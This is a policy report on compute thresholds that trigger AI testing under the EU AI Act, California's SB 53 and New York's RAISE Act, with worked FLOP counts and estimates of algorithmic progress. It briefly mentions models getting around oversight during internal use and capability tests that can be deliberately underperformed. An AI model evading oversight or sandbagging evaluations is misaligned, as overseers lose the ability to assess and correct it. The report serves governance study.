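# Compute-based triggers for AI testing when automated research speeds up algorithmic progress

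## What compute triggers are and why algorithmic progress matters to them

A compute trigger is a rule that takes effect once the computation used to train an AI model passes a fixed amount. It usually requires the developer to notify a regulator and test the model for dangerous capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one in the European Union's AI Act, set at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and another in a US executive order of October 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Computation is also easy to count, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely.

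The computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient ways to train models, and AI systems that do research themselves may find such ways much faster. A compute threshold that covered the right models when lawmakers chose it can later miss equally capable models trained with less computation.

### Training compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer feeds the model data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the output. The computer does this through arithmetic, and each step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation (FLOP). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

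Compute triggers are set in FLOP, the total number of operations used in training. This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. In practice it would take more, because chips run below their rated speed in real training runs. Using an optimistic 2024 rental price for a newer chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶.

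### What a trigger decides

A trigger determines who must test and when, but not what happens after the test. Suppose a rule requires any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to be tested for whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. The compute count alone triggers the test. If the test shows that the model can't help, the rule need not require anything more. If it can, other parts of the rule apply, such as requirements for safeguards against misuse, protection of the parameter files against theft, or limits on release.

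Heim and Koessler split the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which measurable feature those models share, at what value of it the risk starts, and what developers must do above that value. The trigger consists of the feature and the value. They keep the duties separate because they think a rough measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, and that burdensome, irreversible ones should depend on a better measure. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out the full assessment only if it does.

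Developers can also tell from a compute threshold whether a rule applies to them. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists policy proposals that refer only to "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities", and suggests that a compute threshold could clarify which systems those are.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In an example from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), efficiency doubles if a given test score takes half as much compute this year as it did last year. If last year's model needed 10²⁶ FLOP for that score, for instance, this year's would need 5 × 10²⁵. A threshold set just under 10²⁶ would apply to the first model but not the second, even though both get the same score.

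The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research organisation Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. This report uses "algorithmic progress" to cover improvements in both algorithms and data, because the source of a gain matters less for a trigger than its effect.

Effective compute is a model's actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to some reference date or model. For example, a model trained on 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer using the old methods would have needed that much to match it. Heim and Koessler point out that the figure depends on which measure of performance is used to compare the two models, so the same model can have several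 values of effective compute.

The usual formula, C = A · T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, also assumes that doubling A raises capability by the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this formula is misspecified because algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large scales. It offers an extreme alternative in which capability rises in proportion to A only while T is larger than A. Once A overtakes T, capability stays at T² until the developer adds more compute. If the world is anything like that, a much better algorithm does little for a training run that stays under a compute threshold. But the appendix also mentions the possibility that researchers found methods that pay off at large scale because their employers kept scaling up. In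 that case, researchers with a reason to look for methods that work in small runs might find those too.

### Entry thresholds and re-test triggers

A testing rule can use compute in two ways. It can set an entry threshold, which determines whether the rule covers a model or developer, and a re-test trigger, which determines when a covered developer must test again. Algorithmic progress undermines both, but in different ways.

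An entry threshold risks leaving the regulator unaware of a dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a stricter regime, an international ban on training above a threshold, and names two conditions for it to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model people can train below the threshold must be harmless. The second condition also applies to testing. If it fails, a developer can legally train a dangerous model without reporting it.

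When a re-test trigger fails, the regulator already knows about the developer but has an outdated test result. Suppose a developer tests a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and must test again at 4 × 10²⁶. Over the next year, the developer's methods become four times as efficient, and it trains a successor with the same 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has quadrupled, but no new test is due because training compute has not changed.

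Improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on selected examples, better prompting and access to tools, have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still want regulators to count only the main run, partly because developers repeat the later steps so often that recounting each time would be unworkable. They propose instead to repeat the capability tests periodically, and whenever the improved versions amount to a new model family. So although they defend compute as an entry threshold, in effect they do not rely on it for re-testing. They also note that companies can use effective compute internally to decide when their own safety policies call for more tests.

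A regulator can demand internal measurements of efficiency from a developer it already supervises, but not from one it has never heard of. An entry threshold therefore has to rest on something that a developer can easily work out for itself or that outsiders can see.

An entry threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A regulator with a fixed threshold could thus have to oversee a growing number of models, many of them ordinary by then, while dangerous ones become possible below it. Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since the same capability now needs less compute, but also a reason to raise it, since a given capability comes within reach of startups and academics who would struggle to afford the testing.

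### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that no other metric works better than compute as an initial filter for models, though they do not claim that it measures risk well. Four of their reasons matter most for a testing rule.

The first is that training compute correlates with risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, or error on the task it trains on (for a language model, predicting the next piece of text). Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and a model that performs better can do more damage if misused and tends to have more people depending on it. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler describe compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk.

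Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can calculate it as a single number from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Scores on capability tests are harder to determine precisely, and a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on them.

A rule based on compute can also apply before there is a model to test, because a company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run works out beforehand how much compute it will need. The rule can therefore require precautions during training, such as security against theft.

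Finally, outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without needing to see the customer's data or code. So far, though, according to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical means of verifying them.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it gets a less capable model. That holds as long as algorithms stay the same. They acknowledge that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but they classify this as natural progress, not circumvention. That is a fair description of the developer's motive, but whatever the motive, a capable model can fall below the compute threshold and go untested.

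### The objection that compute and risk are coming apart

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the model developer Cohere, when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects the thresholds of that time to fail. She points to small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models of at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. She attributes such gains to better data, training on instructions, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

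These comparisons measure size in parameters rather than compute, and a small model trained on far more data can use as much compute as a large one trained on less. They also set newer models against older ones, so they are good evidence that methods improve but much weaker evidence that extra compute no longer improves capability among models of the same date. The correlation between compute and capability can hold within each year and still shift from one year to the next, so Hooker contradicts Heim and Koessler less than it first appears.

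Hooker makes three other arguments that do not depend on the leaderboard. Scaling laws predict loss, but people have had little success using them to predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Developers can also improve performance by using more compute when the model runs, which a count of training compute leaves out. As smaller models improve, some that ought to be audited will fall under a fixed threshold. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year to select roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked on an index of several measures.

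Heim and Koessler argue that compute should only select models for further scrutiny. Capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safety measures a model needs. This works well for harmless models above the threshold, since the developer can drop the precautions if tests find little. But it does nothing for dangerous models below the threshold, because no one is obliged to test them. To catch those, Heim and Koessler want regulators to review at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs changing. Much of their case depends on their expectation that any change in the relationship between compute and risk will be gradual.

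### The central argument

The worry is that the shift might not be gradual under automated research, where AI systems largely do the AI research and engineering. The argument has the following steps.

1. A compute threshold corresponds to a level of capability only at a given level of algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithmic efficiency rises over time.
3. Automated research may raise it faster than governments revise their thresholds.
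4. So a model with the capability that lawmakers were worried about may fall below the entry threshold, or arrive before the next re-test is due, and go untested.

Much of the literature accepts the first two steps. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that compute governance could become ineffective if algorithms keep improving at their current pace, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about fixed thresholds. Barnett describes a mechanism for the third step, in which a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without another large training run for a regulator to notice. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* comes closest to the whole argument. It treats safety evaluations above a compute threshold as a valuable start, but predicts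 that rapid software progress would quickly make measures based on computing power outdated "for the leading AI developers".

Those developers are also the most likely to have passed any entry threshold already. If automated research begins with them, it will probably make the re-test trigger less reliable first. It would probably affect the entry threshold only later, as their methods spread or as smaller developers automate their own research.

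Step 1 is close to true by definition if compute has a stable relationship to capability while methods stay the same, but that condition is an empirical claim. Step 2 depends on measurement, and the estimates that Barnett collects range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. Step 3 depends on a forecast of how automation will affect the pace of research and on how long a government takes to change a number in a rule.

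The conclusion also depends on the safety margin, which none of the steps mentions. This is the factor by which the threshold lies below the compute at which the dangerous capability is first expected. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the capability would take 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, efficiency has to rise a hundredfold before a dangerous model can be trained below the threshold. If the margin is only threefold, one year of fast algorithmic progress could be enough. The size of the margin is also an empirical matter, and governments have said little about it. Hooker objects that none of the policies includes a reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. Without that reason, there is no stated margin to check.

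## Counting training compute against the legal thresholds

How far a model is from a threshold depends partly on which operations the law counts. The European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act all include compute thresholds. These laws attach different duties to different numbers, and they do not all count the same operations. Both states use 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which the revoked US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on their models.

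### The two European thresholds

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk under the Act if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page keeps this threshold. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

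A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. The guidelines expect the provider to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers typically know whether a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before that run. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use, because later training can push it over.

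A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, though the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A model below the threshold is not presumed harmless. The Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk, but has to find out about it some other way.

The Act defines general-purpose models without giving a number, so the Commission added a threshold in its guidelines. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft had proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its example models below 10²³ were academic and non-profit research projects, which did not represent the models it wanted to cover.

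Providers of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but they do not have to test for dangerous capabilities. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is exempt, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is covered.

### California and New York

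SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A developer must publish a report on such a model, covering basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions, no later than the day it makes the model available to others.

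Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and their reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. California prescribes no particular test. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, so crossing the 10²⁶ threshold leads to testing only through the developer's own framework.

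New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same 10²⁶ definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds a registration duty that bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

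The state laws count integer operations, while the EU AI Act's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers operations "involving floating-point numbers". Any training done in integer arithmetic would therefore count in California but, on a literal reading, not in the EU.

| Threshold | Main duties | When they begin | Models used only inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²³ FLOP (guideline) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | When the provider places the model on the EU market | Covered if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU |
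| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Notification within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line, possibly before training | Same condition |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | Report on each model; for large developers, also a safety framework and risk summaries | Report due by release to others | Large developers send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments |
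| New York, 10²⁶ operations (from 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement for large developers | Report due by release; disclosure statement before development in the state | As in California |

### Models that never leave the developer

A model that speeds up AI research is useful to its developer before anyone else has access to it, so it matters a good deal whether a threshold covers internal use.

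It is unclear whether the EU's duties cover a model used only inside the company that built it. The duties fall on those who place a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. But the guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if it is used internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. If a company uses an unreleased model to design its next commercial one, the company could call this research and the Commission could call it essential to a product. The guidelines do not settle which is right. *Beyond Training* cites an analysis by Pistillo that finds only narrow exceptions for internally deployed systems, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply in practice.

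In both California and New York, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose the alternative schedule and tell the state, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

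These duties apply only to frontier models, even when the developer is already covered. If a company follows a 10²⁶-operation model with a better one trained from scratch on 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the new model falls outside the definition, whether the company releases it or keeps it for research. The law then doesn't require the company to give the state a report on its best model.

### Two ways to count

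The Commission's guidelines offer two methods. The first starts from the model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

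where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the text, which is small unless the texts are very long compared with the width of the model's layers. The guidelines state this condition using the total number of parameters instead of layer width. Practically every large model meets the condition in that form, so a legal text should not copy it as it stands.

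The second method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is their rated speed and U is the share of that speed they achieved. In another example, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation for 370,000 chip-hours at 989 trillion operations per second, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Providers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, but the choice of method can change the result by more than that. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. A model could therefore fall below the EU threshold by one method, at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and above it by the other, at 1.1 × 10²⁵. They recommend that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean, here about 9.5 × 10²⁴. The mean may still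 be wrong, but using it stops a developer from picking the lower figure, and a large gap between the two gives the regulator a reason to ask questions.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Two models from 2024 show what the count can miss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts its training data at about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

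6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

almost four times the EU threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released that December, is a mixture-of-experts model. It divides most of its parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so the count is

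6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a third of the EU threshold. With all 671 billion parameters the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, and the model would seem to need more compute than Llama. The Commission offers the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and it defines P as the total. A rule that applied it to all models would get this one wrong by a factor of 18.

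The chip-based method is less decisive. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed and utilisation in the Commission's example. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which its chips have twice the rated speed. Using that speed with the same 50% utilisation gives 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. This second figure is almost certainly too high, since the arithmetic the model needed comes to a third of it. A chip-based estimate is only as accurate as its utilisation figure, so a regulator should ask developers to measure utilisation rather than assume it.

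DeepSeek also compared the chat versions of the two models. They scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 88.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 88.6% for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 led by 59.1% to 51.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 90.2% to 73.8% on the MATH-500 mathematics test. It also led by 42.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. DeepSeek chose the tests and ran the comparison, and none of the tests measures whether a model can help build a weapon. Still, the margins are large enough that DeepSeek-V3 was very probably at least as capable as Llama in general, with less than a tenth of the counted compute.

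By late 2024, the EU threshold led the AI Act to presume high capabilities in Llama, while the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, would have needed a separate designation. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and think that 10²⁵ includes too many older ones. This would not fix the problem, because neither Llama nor DeepSeek-V3 would cross the higher threshold.

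### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The calculations above cover the main training run, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

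This later training used to take negligible compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on examples took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the main run. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, they put the share of all later training at about 20%. A year earlier, they had not expected such a shift.

All three laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California and New York add the compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to that of the original run. In the EU, only computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters counts toward the 10²³ threshold. For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate synthetic training data with an AI model.

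Generating data can take more computation than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training step would have missed over 99% of the computation.

The same can happen with language models. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best ten for training, and must count the computation for all 100. If the model that generates the samples is the same size as the one trained on them, generating all 100 takes about 200 operations per parameter per token of sample length, and training on the ten takes about 60. A developer who applied the 6PD formula to only the ten samples would leave out more than three quarters of the computation. The state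 laws do not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether they count the computation used to generate it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold unless the data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues, the Commission's outside experts, would count it only if the data depends on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's moves did. They would exclude compute used to generate data that a developer could reuse to train other models. If a developer has an older model write a private collection of textbook exercises, that compute counts under the guidelines but not under their test. The experts' test has a clearer rationale, but the Commission's is harder to exploit because developers can't avoid the count by preparing data in advance.

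The guidelines also contain a more generous exemption, for distillation. The compute used to generate the larger "parent" model's output counts toward the smaller model's total if the output is private, but the compute used to train the parent does not. DeepSeek, for example, used distillation from a model in its R1 series to improve DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. Under the exemption, a developer could train a parent with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, keep it in the laboratory and sell only a distilled model that falls below the threshold. The parent would come under the Act only if its internal use counted as placing it on the market.

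To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This is sensible if the aim is to estimate total compute, because a 20% error matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But a small share of the compute can greatly change what the model can do. They note that the last fifth of DeepSeek-R1's training improved its reasoning out of proportion to the compute it used.

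### Modified models

When a developer keeps training its own model, the European Commission regards the result as the same model. The developer's duty to assess risk continues throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. The EU therefore has no compute-based trigger for re-testing. California and New York ask for a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, and let the developer explain in its own framework what that means.

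Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The state laws define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used or intends to use, which seems to exempt a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's model.

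The one-third rule covers only very large modifications. For Llama 3.1 405B, a modification would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the total training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. Much smaller modifications can matter. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. The gain was on one narrow test, and small models tend to lack the broader reasoning of large ones. But a dangerous skill can also be narrow, and for such a skill, a third of the original compute is a poor guide to whether a new test is needed.

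### Computation outside the count

None of these thresholds counts the computation spent when a model runs, so Hooker's objection applies to all of them. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts. The hundredfold gap is illustrative rather than measured, and the actual gap will vary from task to task. Even a much smaller gap would be enough to move a model with the same capability from above a threshold to below it.

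The EU count also leaves out most experiment compute, which developers use to test research ideas. The guidelines exempt computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", giving the example of exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods. This keeps the count manageable, since a developer would otherwise have to divide years of experiments among its models. It also means that a developer can use a lot of compute to find a better method and report only the smaller training run that follows.

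If AI systems run the experiments, interpret the results and write the next training program, humans may not have learnt the lessons, and on a literal reading that exemption would not apply. The provider would then have to count the compute used in the experiments, under the general rule that everything contributing to capabilities counts. The Commission probably did not have this case in mind. A similar rule should address it expressly, because otherwise two developers with the same model and the same experiments could report very different totals, depending on how much of the research each had left to AI.

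## Measuring how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

How long a threshold keeps catching a given capability depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If C(t) is the least training compute that reaches a fixed level of capability at date t, the annual rate is

r = C(t) ÷ C(t + 1 year)

If the compute needed falls to a fifth in a year, r is 5, which researchers write as "5× a year". Some report a halving time instead, which is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r months. The compute needed halves every 7.6 months at 3× a year, every 3.6 months at 10×, and about every two months at 60×.

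Researchers have to infer C(t) because developers seldom try to reach an old capability with as little compute as possible. Their central estimates of how fast it falls range from about 2× to about 60× a year. Some of that spread is statistical noise, but much of it arises because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

### Fitting scaling laws to past models

The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they had the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on a standard collection of text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. They started from a scaling law in which loss L falls as the model and its dataset grow:

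L = a ÷ P^α + b ÷ D^β

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The researchers then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had seen more data. A model published Y years after the reference date counts as having P × e^(gY) parameters and D × e^(hY) tokens. Because training compute is proportional to P × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

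Their preferred fit gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×, and is usually rounded to 3×. This rate is close to the one for image recognition, where Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* puts the doubling time at nine months.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten best gives a similar median but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, and halving the compute needed every 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold reduction each year. Developers increased compute and improved their methods over the same years, so researchers cannot cleanly separate the two effects in the data. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls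 this assumption "clearly false" and accepts Parker Whitfill's critique that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run, and excludes anything developers do to a model afterwards. It also provides little information about very small models. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000×, but no comparison between models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×.

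### Placing models on a common scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is a long way from the capabilities that worry lawmakers. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are closer, but most last only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for a score is

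score = σ(s × (K − d))

where K is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, s how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Because the tests overlap, the fit can rank two models that never took the same one. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

The next step relates capability to compute:

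K = k × ln C + q

In this model, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and q is the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k required models that differ in compute but share methods and data. Three families from Meta, the original LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, met this condition, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, q rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

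Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from twelve models. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives an estimate of 4× a year. Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, so extra compute raises capability less, methods must have contributed more, and the estimate rises to 20×. With statistical error included, the three families give a range of 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues (2025) also calculated the rate for the models with the best methods rather than the most capable models, and got 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

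### Watching later models catch up

One method avoids most of these assumptions. It picks a capability level, finds each model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through those models. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The compute figures came from Epoch AI, and the capability scores came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks, and Scher drew a separate line for every five points on the index.

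The median line falls 16× a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data falls 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models make the speed more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher on the tests. A tenfold reduction over that period is equivalent to about 40× a year.

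Individual lines are much less believable. They range from 2× to 30,000× a year, and each is based on between two and eight models. The 30,000× line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. xAI had used more compute than it needed, and as Scher points out, nobody made a tenfold improvement in algorithms that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the better figure to quote.

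Ho and colleagues (2025) tried the same method in an appendix. They got a median of about 10× and a range of 2× to 400×, and considered it less reliable than their main estimate. Scher replies that the main estimate uses only twelve models to find k, whereas this method uses many more. It does use more models overall, but each of its lines is based on less data than their estimate of k.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored about 66 on the index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. A critic who thought Scher's method exaggerated progress predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirteenth as much, so their forecasts were similar despite their disagreement about the method. The forecast period has ended, but a fair check of either prediction has to use the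 2025 version of the index.

### Removing innovations one at a time

All three methods infer progress from models that developers happened to build. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments called ablations. They replaced one component of a small modern language model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components, such as newer ways of encoding word order, saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together saved 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they could not test, the total stayed below 100×, far below 22,000×.

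They then trained models of several sizes and found that much of the missing gain could come from scale. Current language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, but the exponent is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. No single number can then describe how much better the transformer is. The saving grows in proportion to

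C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, which takes larger runs to reach, it needed 29 times as much.

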